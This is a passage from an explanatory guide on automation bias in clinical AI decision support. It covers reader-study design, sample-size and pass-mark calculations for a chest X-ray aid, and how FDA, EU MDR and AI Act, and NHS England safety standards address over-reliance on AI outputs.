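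Their experiment also shows why researchers should decide in advance how to treat missing answers. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and all 50 missing answers came from this group. The group rejected 17.6% of correct advice if missing answers are counted as rejections, and 10.8% if they are excluded. In practice, a doctor who runs out of time may do nothing, ask for help or follow the software, so a timed study should record which of these each participant would do.

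Which decision the study records also matters. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The survey had two versions, and cases with a right estimate in one had a wrong estimate in the other, so that differences in case difficulty balanced out. Residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as annual screening or a biopsy.

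When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents chose the correct category in 93 of 150 assessments. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they still chose a plan that followed the AI's mistake. A study that recorded only the category would have counted all 18 as successes, although the patient might have missed a biopsy or had an unnecessary one.

Judging clinicians by the category they choose can also make their performance look worse than it is. When the AI correctly estimated a high risk of cancer, residents in their first three years chose the right category in 44% of cases but the right plan in 92%.

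Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that residents are more likely to defer to the AI when choosing a plan than when choosing a category. They report that the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of assessments. This doesn't fit their totals. Residents chose the right plan in 101 assessments with wrong estimates, and at most 75 of these can have had the right category, so at least 26 had the wrong one. Nobody judged the cases without AI either, so some of the 18 residents' plans might have been wrong even without it. The study is still a good reason to record both decisions, but it is weak evidence about which is more vulnerable to automation bias.

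It also shows that an average can hide which users are at greatest risk. Overall, residents made correct plans 17 percentage points less often when the estimate was wrong than when it was right. The gap was 32 points for residents in their first three years and one point for more advanced residents.

In the study of the X-ray aid, residents should say whether the film shows a pneumothorax and then whether they would send the patient home, order a CT scan, call the specialist or start treatment.

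### How many readers and cases

Suppose the hospital expects residents to follow about 30% of the software's misses, and wants to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. If every judgement were independent, the number needed would be:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. With p = 0.30 and d = 0.10, n is about 81.

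But one resident's judgements are not independent. Someone who trusts an unmarked film in one case is likely to do so in the next, so ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people. The within-reader correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. The design effect shows how much larger it makes the sample, where m is the number of wrong-AI cases per reader:

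design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten cases per reader and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The hospital therefore needs 81 × 2.8, or about 227, judgements from 23 readers. The correlation is usually a guess at this stage, so the calculation is worth repeating with several values.

| Wrong-AI cases per reader | Correlation | Judgements needed | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
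| 5 | 0.2 | 146 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 118 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 227 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 373 | 38 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 389 | 20 |

Doubling the number of cases per reader from 10 to 20 reduces the number of readers needed by only three. At a correlation of 0.2, the hospital would need at least 17 readers no matter how many cases each one read.

These figures cover one kind of error, so a study of both misses and false marks needs ten films of each per reader. Measuring right-to-wrong switches takes more films or more readers, because a switch can occur only on a film the resident reads correctly unaided. If residents get half of the ten films right on their own, each resident provides five usable judgements, and the hospital needs 30 readers.

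The formula also doesn't account for differences between films. If all 23 residents read the same ten misses, the result could be precise but apply only to ten unusual films. Giving residents different films reduces this risk. The Seoul study has the opposite problem, because its confidence intervals allow for variation between images but not between clinicians. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did group the answers by reader in their main analysis of automation bias.

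Many departments have fewer than 23 residents. With 12 residents and ten misses each, the margin of error grows to about 14 points, so a result of 30% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 16% to 44%. The hospital could run the study with others buying the same product, or ask the manufacturer for its results, including any human-factors validation it did for US regulators. The hospital would then have to check that the readers and working conditions in the manufacturer's tests resembled its own.

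### Setting pass marks in advance

Before anyone sees the data, the team should write down a pass mark, which is the result that users must achieve with the tool for the project to move to the next stage. People who have already spent a year on a project can usually find reasons to accept a poor result, such as residents following the software in 45% of the cases it misses.

The numbers should come from the hazard analysis where possible. For the X-ray aid, they might be:

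| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses that residents also call normal | Upper end of the 95% confidence interval no higher than 40% | The hazard log assumes that residents will detect 60% of these pneumothoraces. |
| Residents' detection of those same pneumothoraces, compared with unaided reading | No more than 10 points lower with the tool | This is the clinical team's judgement of the largest acceptable loss. |
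| False marks accepted | No more than 23% | Above this, the department would have more false alarms than without the tool. |
| Correct marks rejected | No more than 10% | At about 18%, the department would find no more pneumothoraces than without the tool. |

The first two marks need to be read together. If residents find 80% of these pneumothoraces unaided and 60% with the tool, the estimate matches the log's assumption, but the tool has made them much worse. If they find only 45% unaided, the log's assumption was probably unrealistic from the start, and the team should revise the risk rating.

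The first mark is hard to meet because it uses the upper end of the confidence interval. With 23 readers and an observed rate of 30%, the interval runs from about 20% to 40%, so the residents would only just pass. They would have a roughly even chance of passing if their true rate is 30%, and about an 85% chance if it is 25%. A hospital that wants a better chance of passing at 30% needs more readers. The comparison between aided and unaided reading needs its own sample-size calculation.

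The team should apply the pass marks to each user group separately and agree beforehand what it will do if a group fails. It might change the display, restrict the tool to certain users or abandon the project. Any retest needs new films, because residents may remember the old ones. Whoever will sign off the results should receive the pass marks before the study begins.

### The supervised pilot

In a supervised pilot, treating doctors see the output for the first time. A few trained residents might use the X-ray aid on certain nights, while a radiologist reads every film before the patient leaves. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends limited privileges for the software, explicit human approval of its outputs and a fallback procedure that staff have already tested.

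A pilot can reveal workarounds, such as residents entering "normal" to unlock the tool's output, and use of the tool on films the hospital has excluded. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists the traces that human review leaves, including edits, overrides and accepted outputs. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends comparing clinicians with and without AI on changed decisions, review time, extra investigations and errors with clinical consequences.

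Eight weeks at 25 films a night would include about 28 pneumothoraces, of which the software would miss around three. If residents caught all three, this would be reassuring but would not confirm the rate from the reader study. Residents may also check films less carefully because they know a radiologist will check every one. The pilot is mainly useful for showing whether the department uses the tool as the reader study assumed.

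#### Reporting the results with DECIDE-AI

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical evaluations of this kind, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises DECIDE-AI's four concerns as clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.

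According to the checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe the medical problem, current standard practice, and the intended patients and users. They should also explain how the tool will fit into the care pathway and what effect they expect it to have, including on patients. The suggested contents of the abstract include the number of users as well as patients, the main safety outcomes and the human factors evaluated. A hospital that has written a user description and a hazard log will already have much of this material.

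According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, Vasey and colleagues considered adding users' trust to their reporting guideline but left it out because there is no commonly accepted way to measure trust in a clinical AI. The guideline also sets no pass marks, so a hospital could report every item faithfully and still have a tool that is unsafe to use.

Many published evaluations omit most of the items. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found that the six studies it reviewed reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. Only one study described the characteristics of its users. None reported whether the AI's recommendations, malfunctions or users' mistakes had led to errors, so a hospital cannot tell whether no errors occurred or nobody looked for them.

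## What the US regulator asks for

US law does not require every developer to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so a hospital that tests its residents with an AI tool may be the first to run such a test. In December 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and that software can reach clinicians without FDA review. Other decision support software is a device, and its manufacturer generally has to submit evidence before selling it, but that evidence may include little about how users respond when the tool is wrong.

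### The four criteria for exemption

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the law. The FDA's guidance on how it interprets them, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives dozens of examples. For each criterion, the table shows one tool from the guidance that meets it and one that fails it. A tool in the middle column must still meet the other three criteria to be exempt.

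| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs: the software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns of repeated measurements. | Lists follow-up options based on a radiologist's written report of low bone density | Marks abnormalities on an X-ray |
| 2. Medical information: it displays, analyses or prints information such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline. | Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration |
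| 3. Recommendations: it supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient with diabetes |
| 4. Independent review: it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. | Matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment guidelines, shows which criteria the patient meets and points out missing data | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases, but does not disclose which facts it used or which mattered most |

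In the guidance, every example that fails the medical-information criterion also fails the input criterion, so in practice the two work as a single test of what goes into the software. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It acknowledges a continuum between the two and does not say how many readings make a pattern.

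The FDA counts image-analysis software as a device because of its inputs, however well the software explains its conclusions. This includes mammography software, polyp detectors and the chest X-ray aid. Software that looks for atrial fibrillation in an electrocardiogram is also a device. The FDA takes the same view of software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, even if it uses only information from the patient's record. But the FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and a hospital should ask to see a product's authorisation instead of assuming it has one.

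A language-model assistant may need no FDA review at all if it suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and a doctor can review its reasons. Yet in Qazi's trial, flawed advice from this kind of assistant misled doctors who had been trained in AI.

### Where the guidance deals with automation bias

The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. Its definition of automation bias covers errors of commission and omission.

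The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions from the section on recommendations to the section on independent review, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. Another law firm's summary, Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), misleadingly reports that the FDA removed the discussion and so expanded the ways clinicians can use software that is not a device. A developer who read only that summary might conclude that an urgent alert could now be exempt.

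The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks fails the independent-review criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to such software has not changed.

The FDA's drafting caused some of the confusion. In the January 6 text, the agency still stated that time-critical software failed the recommendations criterion. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) suggested this might be an oversight. The January 29 correction deleted such wording from two pages, but several examples in the corrected text still describe time-critical tools as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

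Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical, though the examples help a little. The FDA regulates software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but not software that estimates the risk of complications 90 days after a lung transplant. Advice on back pain can escape oversight if the pain is chronic, but not if it is acute and follows an injury. Predicting that a patient with heart failure will need hospital admission also counts as time-critical, although that example gives no time frame.

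The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when clinicians have to act urgently. Cooley objects that the agency's only citation for this is an aeronautics paper from 2004, before smartphones were widely used. This objection is weak, since much of the basic research on automation bias comes from aviation, but the evidence is more mixed than the FDA suggests. In Rosbach's pathology experiment, a countdown made experts rely more on the AI but did not make them abandon correct answers more often.

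The rule makes sense even if urgency does not increase automation bias, because the criterion is whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. Someone who has to act within a minute probably can't, however sceptical they are.

### What a clinician must be able to review

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information:

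- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients
- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including missing or unexpected data

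The regulator asks developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, so that users aren't overloaded. Some developers had doubted that they could explain a complex AI model's logic to a doctor. According to National Law Review, the 2026 text seems to give them more freedom, because a description of the general approach may be enough.

These recommendations are sensible, but a clinician who can review the basis for the software's advice may still not do so. The legal test concerns whether the developer intends the software to make that review possible, so software can meet it even if clinicians show automation bias when they use it. In some of the experiments described earlier, clinicians followed bad advice after consulting all the information they needed to reject it.

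The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion, but it sets no pass mark. If a product is exempt, its developer has no FDA submission in which to report the results, so a hospital has to ask the developer for them.

### Software that gives a single recommendation

Under the 2022 guidance, software that recommended one specific diagnosis or treatment was a device, while software that offered a list of options could be exempt. The FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails the recommendations criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements.

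Such software can remain a device in law while the FDA chooses not to act, and the agency could change that policy without a new act of Congress. Cooley's description of the software as potentially "non-device" goes further than the guidance.

One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data (measurements of how a sample absorbs or emits light) to diagnose the infection, the FDA would continue to regulate it.

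National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. This is a serious gap because many infections have more than one reasonable treatment. A developer could mistakenly believe that only one is appropriate, and a clinician shown only that treatment would get no hint of the others.

However, the old preference for lists may not have protected patients much. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists gave the model's wrong top diagnosis much more often when it came in a list of five than when it came alone, though the model made different mistakes in the two formats. This suggests the number of options shown doesn't reliably predict whether a doctor will think independently.

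### Clearer rules or less review

Supporters of the new guidance can argue that it mainly makes the rules easier to apply. Cooley calls the changes incremental and expects the added examples to help developers. Software that analyses images or warns of an emergency is still a device, and this distinction matters most for those products.

Critics can point to the products that no longer face enforcement. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that more technologies can now go on sale without prior FDA review. DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, agrees that clinicians should understand a recommendation but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. The FDA also made the changes without first seeking public comment, according to National Law Review.

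Each reading is right about a different kind of tool. Little has changed for a hospital buying a chest X-ray aid or a sepsis alert. But a hospital buying an assistant that suggests one diagnosis from a written record now has more reason to test it, because the FDA may not have seen any evidence on it.

### How much evidence about users a manufacturer submits

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA clears the product if it agrees. Other devices go through De Novo classification, which is for new types of device with no equivalent, or through premarket approval, which is more demanding.

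The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) covers all three routes. The agency published this final, non-binding guidance on May 29 and began applying it to new submissions on August 1. The guidance sorts submissions into three categories.

| Category | When it applies | Evidence about users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manufacturer has modified a device without changing its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. | A conclusion and a brief summary |
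| 2 | The device has no critical tasks, the modification does not add or affect any, or the manufacturer has good reasons not to submit test data. | The Category 1 material, descriptions of the users, uses, settings, training and interface, known use problems, and the reasons for not submitting test data |
| 3 | The device has new or affected critical tasks, and test data are needed. | A full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the results of human-factors validation |

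Human-factors validation tests, at the end of development, whether users make errors with the device that could cause serious harm. In the 2022 draft of the guidance, any new or affected critical task was enough to put a submission in Category 3. The final version adds a question, Decision Point D, about whether the manufacturer should submit validation data. The answer depends on how safely people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is and whether existing risk controls are adequate. Fiala and Maiorana explain that these factors have no fixed order of importance and that others can also matter, such as the clinical impact of using the device.

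The chest X-ray aid shows why this matters for automation bias. All the tasks in its risk analysis were critical, but its interface is simple, with only a box and a score. Its manufacturer could argue that doctors have used similar displays for years and submit a Category 2 rationale without test data. The FDA might disagree, since Maiorana says AI is changing what counts as complex. The simplicity of a display has little to do with how hard it is to notice a misplaced box.

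Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, doubts that the added question will save manufacturers much work. In her experience, FDA reviewers expect to see results from human-factors studies, and manufacturers should be ready to share them even if the guidance suggests they need not submit them. The FDA's electronic form now includes questions about human factors for every submission, which Lenz thinks could lead to more validation studies.

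#### When the algorithm changes but the screen does not

Fiala and Maiorana's example of Category 1 is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. The manufacturer changes the algorithm's ability to detect lesions but not the interface, so it has to submit only a summary and a short statement that human factors are unaffected. The FDA still receives a 510(k) for the change.

This reasoning works for a machine whose users mainly press buttons, but users of detection software also respond to how often it is right. They see a better algorithm fail less often, so they might search the areas it leaves unmarked less carefully.

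The team-sensitivity formula from the hazard analysis shows what could happen. Suppose software detects 90% of lesions, and doctors accept 95% of its correct marks and find 80% of the lesions it misses:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 93.5%

The manufacturer then raises the software's sensitivity to 95%. If doctors behave as before, team sensitivity rises to 94.25%. But if they start finding fewer than 65% of the lesions the software misses, team sensitivity falls below 93.5%, and the team misses more lesions than it did before the update. These figures are illustrative, and the FDA's example contains no evidence that doctors respond this way. A hospital that receives such an update could check how its doctors respond by repeating part of its reader study.

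Fiala and Maiorana stress that the submission category affects only what goes into the submission, not how much testing a manufacturer should do. The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep human-factors information whether or not they submit it, so a Category 1 or 2 product may have useful test results that a hospital can request.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published in January, deals with AI more directly. It is on the FDA's list of guidance to finalise, but it is labelled "not for implementation", so manufacturers can treat it only as an indication of the agency's thinking.

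The draft separates two questions that people can confuse when they look at a single accuracy figure. Performance validation tests whether the device meets its specifications, for example by measuring sensitivity and specificity. Human-factors validation or a usability evaluation tests whether the intended users can use it safely and effectively. The FDA also cites an earlier principle that developers should study the performance of the "human-AI team" when a person is involved in the decision.

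A manufacturer can validate an AI device's output in several ways, including a diagnostic accuracy study, a reader study or a trial that measures patients' outcomes. For a diagnostic device, the FDA calls accuracy the key measure. Because a reader study is only one of the options, a hospital can't assume that a cleared product has been through one.

#### The usability appendix

The appendix on usability covers devices for which the manufacturer does not have to submit a human-factors validation report. According to the appendix, users may have no way to verify some AI outputs. A doctor can follow a simple decision tree, but may not understand why a deep neural network made a recommendation, even with full information about the network.

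The FDA expects more difficulty when users have little training in interpreting such models, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism, and when updates change the model. A night resident using the chest X-ray aid could face three of these conditions at once.

A usability evaluation should show that users can find the information they need and apply it. For a more complex device, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. Recording both is the right approach because users can explain the output correctly and still act on it wrongly. But to measure automation bias, the study would also need enough cases in which the AI was wrong.

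The draft is rightly cautious about two common safeguards. It warns that explanations and visualisations could significantly mislead users if the manufacturer has not designed them well and tested them with those users. It also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control that risk.

#### Accuracy figures that leave out the hard cases

Some AI devices reject images they classify as poor quality. The FDA warns that these images may be the difficult ones, and that leaving them out can make a device look more accurate than it is. The agency recommends counting the rejected cases and recalculating accuracy as if the device had got them all wrong.

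Suppose 200 films show a pneumothorax. The software rejects 20 and detects the pneumothorax in 162 of the other 180, for a sensitivity of 90%. If the 20 rejected films count as misses, sensitivity is 162 / 200, or 81%. The lower figure is the worst case, since the software might have detected the pneumothorax in some of the rejected films.

A doctor will still have to diagnose those 20 patients from their films without the tool. The experiment on withheld predictions suggests that doctors may do this less well than they would if they had never had the tool.

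### The proposal for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. The paper creates no new requirements. It proposes a risk framework with two axes, an evaluation based on competencies, and shadow deployment (silent running) as one form of evidence.

Each kind of evidence would also need tests with users. An evaluation of only the model's competencies would measure standalone performance, which was much higher than team performance in the GPT-4 trial described earlier. Silent running also measures only standalone performance, and it is harder to arrange for an assistant that answers typed questions, since clinicians have little reason to type questions if they won't see the answers.

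### What clearance does not show about a hospital's users

FDA clearance means the agency found a product substantially equivalent to an existing device for a stated use. It does not show how often doctors in a particular hospital will follow the tool when it is wrong. The manufacturer may have submitted no new human-factors test data. If it did test the tool with users, they may have been specialists with no patients waiting, whereas the hospital may give it to residents working at night.

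A validation study is meant to identify use errors that could cause serious harm, so it may be too small to measure how often they happen. Even a study that found none would not rule them out. A hospital that needs an error rate for its hazard log has to get it from a reader study.

Local patients can also change how the tool appears to its users. The FDA's 2025 draft includes an example of a public summary for an invented heart-disease screening tool with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 83%. In the example's development data, 20% of patients had the disease, and 56% of positive results were correct. At a hospital where only 5% of patients had it, the calculation would be:

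(0.05 × 0.87) / (0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.17) = 21%

Nearly four out of five positive results would then be false, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Staff might start to dismiss its correct warnings too, which is known as disuse. This would be hard to predict from a manufacturer's test in which most positive results were correct.

Before relying on a manufacturer's evidence, a hospital should ask which human-factors category the submission used, who took part in any user testing, which version of the software they tested, and how many wrong outputs they saw. If the manufacturer has since changed the algorithm under Category 1, the test results may show how users responded to an older version that made different mistakes.

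## What European Union and United Kingdom rules ask for

In the European Union (EU), every manufacturer of a medical device has to show how it dealt with user errors, whereas US rules let some manufacturers apply to sell a device without submitting results from user testing. A newer EU law on AI mentions automation bias by name, but its main duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The United Kingdom has no comparable AI law. In England, two NHS standards call for both the manufacturer and the hospital to write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

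### Use error in the Medical Device Regulation

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, covers automation bias under the broader heading of use error, without naming it. Manufacturers must reduce, as far as possible, the risks that come from a device's ergonomic features and the place where people will use it. They must also consider the users' knowledge, experience, education and training. A manufacturer that offers the chest X-ray aid to emergency departments should therefore consider tired residents as well as radiologists in a quiet room.

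The MDR also requires manufacturers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must control risks in the order described earlier for ISO 14971, with design changes first and warnings and training last. Most software that informs a diagnosis needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check devices.

Manufacturers must also write a clinical evaluation, which uses clinical data to show that the device works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The MDR defines clinical performance as a device's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and so benefit patients, when people use it as the manufacturer intended. The X-ray aid's purpose is to help doctors find pneumothoraces, so testing the software without doctors gives incomplete evidence that it works.

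### The standards for risk and usability

The MDR sets goals, and manufacturers usually follow voluntary international standards to meet them. If the European Commission has listed the European version of a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

ISO 14971, the standard on risk, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The experiments described earlier make it hard to call over-reliance unpredictable. But the standard does not say how much risk is acceptable, so each manufacturer has to set its own limit and defend it.

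IEC 62366-1 covers usability. For the X-ray aid, its main steps would be:

1. The manufacturer describes the users, the patients and the place of use.
2. It looks for ways in which using the display could lead to harm, such as a resident who takes an unmarked film as normal and sends a patient home with a pneumothorax.
3. It tests early versions with users and changes the design.
4. It tests the finished display with users on the scenarios that could cause serious harm. The standard calls this a summative evaluation, and it serves much the same purpose as the FDA's human-factors validation.

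The standard defines use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The definition covers errors of commission and omission.

The process does not cover abnormal use, which is a deliberate departure from normal use that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control through the interface. Automation bias fits this definition poorly because it is rarely deliberate, and the manufacturer might reduce it by hiding the output until the doctor has recorded a reading. A manufacturer would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that a doctor who skips the film and reads only the marks has chosen to ignore the instructions.

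### Four duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies alongside the MDR. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes the MDR as the more specific rule and the AI Act as the general one. The AI Act calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider (here, the X-ray aid's manufacturer) and the organisation that uses it the deployer (the hospital). Four of the Act's articles deal most directly with over-reliance on "high-risk" systems.

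| Article | Who must act | Duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Provider | Identify, test for and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse | The provider chooses the measures and thresholds for its tests. |
| 13: Information | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | The accuracy figure can describe the software alone. |
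| 14: Human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and override it | Awareness of automation bias is enough, with no test of resistance to it. |
| 26: Duties of deployers | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system | The article does not say how to show that they are competent. |

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware that they may trust its output too readily, a tendency it calls automation bias. These people must also be able to understand the system's limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for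 diagnoses.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the film and a specialist to call. But a hospital could also name as overseer the night resident, who is the person the software is most likely to mislead.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this division of responsibility, arguing that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A manufacturer can warn about over-reliance, but it does not control a hospital's workload at night.

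### Which duties apply to medical devices, and when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, changed the AI Act's timetable when it came into force on July 27, 2026. It sets a date of December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

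The X-ray aid falls under the second date. It is high-risk under Article 6(1) because the MDR is one of the laws listed in Annex I and the aid needs a notified body's certificate. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also gives August 2028 as the date for medical devices, a year later than the AI Act originally set.

| Rule | When it applies to an AI medical device |
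|---|---|
| MDR duties on use error, risk and clinical evaluation | Now |
| AI literacy (Article 4 of the AI Act) | Now, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Articles 9, 13 and 14 | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 26 | August 2, 2028 |
| All four articles, for a product already on the market on that date | Only after a significant change to its design, or by August 2, 2030 if public authorities are its intended users |

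Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so a triage tool that is a medical device could fall under both dates. The Omnibus specifies which approval procedure such a product follows but not clearly which date applies, so a hospital would be safer planning for December 2027.

The literacy duty is the main AI Act rule about staff that hospitals already have to follow. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account people's experience and the setting. The Omnibus removed an earlier requirement to ensure a sufficient level of literacy and added that hospitals do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A one-hour training session might comply, although much longer training did not protect the doctors in Qazi's trial from automation bias.

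#### Products already on the market

Suppose the X-ray aid goes on sale in June 2028 and a private hospital buys it a year later. Under the Omnibus, the exemption depends on when the manufacturer sold the first unit of that model, so the hospital's copy is also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The exemption also covers deployers, so Article 26 would not require the hospital to assign trained overseers for this tool. A publicly owned hospital might have to comply by August 2030, depending on whether it counts as a public authority.

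Before the law was final, Soares (2026) reported on the dispute over this exemption in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole" that gives companies a reason to launch risky systems early. The gap is smaller for medical devices than for recruitment software, because the MDR still applies to medical devices. Medical software also changes often, and a significant change to the design ends the exemption. But the prospect of losing the exemption could discourage a manufacturer from fixing a tool that misses small pneumothoraces.

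#### Whether Article 14 will ever apply to devices in full

The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, where it can limit AI Act duties because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission can limit Articles 9, 13 and 14 but not Article 26. It could therefore narrow the wording on automation bias for medical devices a year before that wording takes effect, if it decides that the MDR's general duty on use error protects patients equally well.

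A larger change may follow from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the MDR and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework. The industry group MedTech Europe wants manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the device laws alone. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complains that the Omnibus did not provide for this but did give industrial AI an exemption.

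A single set of rules would save manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but the duty on human oversight could be lost when the AI Act's requirements move into the MDR. Gilbert, who has been researching the question with medtech lawyers, told Medical Device Network that medical devices need the requirements of Article 14 and that it is uncertain whether the MDR will include all of the AI Act's requirements. His concern is justified, because the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce use error but leaves them to recognise over-reliance as an example of it.

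### The paired safety standards in England

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the product. Both cover medical devices as well as other health IT. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risk in proportion to the product, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital also needs a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management.

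Under each standard, the organisation keeps a hazard log and writes a safety case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, adds that the manufacturer's documents must be good enough for the hospital to make its own informed risk assessment. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells hospitals to consider how they will deploy and use the product, check that the developer complies with DCB0129, and assess the clinical risk.

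Having both the manufacturer and the hospital keep a log suits automation bias, because some of its causes lie in the product and others in the department. But it can also let each side rely on the other to control the risk. The manufacturer's log might list "the clinician reads every film" as a control, while the hospital's log lists "the manufacturer has assessed the product". Both logs would then look complete even though nobody had tested whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

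The review states that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. This means that they have to take the standards seriously and should have a good reason for departing from them. NHS England's advice for developers overstates this duty by calling compliance "legally required". Since July 2025, the government has had the power to make such standards binding on these bodies, and since February 2026 on IT suppliers as well. It will probably use both powers for future versions of the two standards. In the meantime, the NHS advises hospitals not to adopt a product that fails to meet the standards, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to comply.

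The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address AI. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory and identified AI governance as a gap. Participants also thought the current ways of checking compliance were insufficient. A public consultation followed, with a closing date of September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. HTN, a health technology news site, reported that the consultation asked, among other things, whether other risk management standards should replace these two. NHS England has not yet published its response, so a hospital buying a tool now should work to the 2018 versions.

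### The medicines regulator and its national commission

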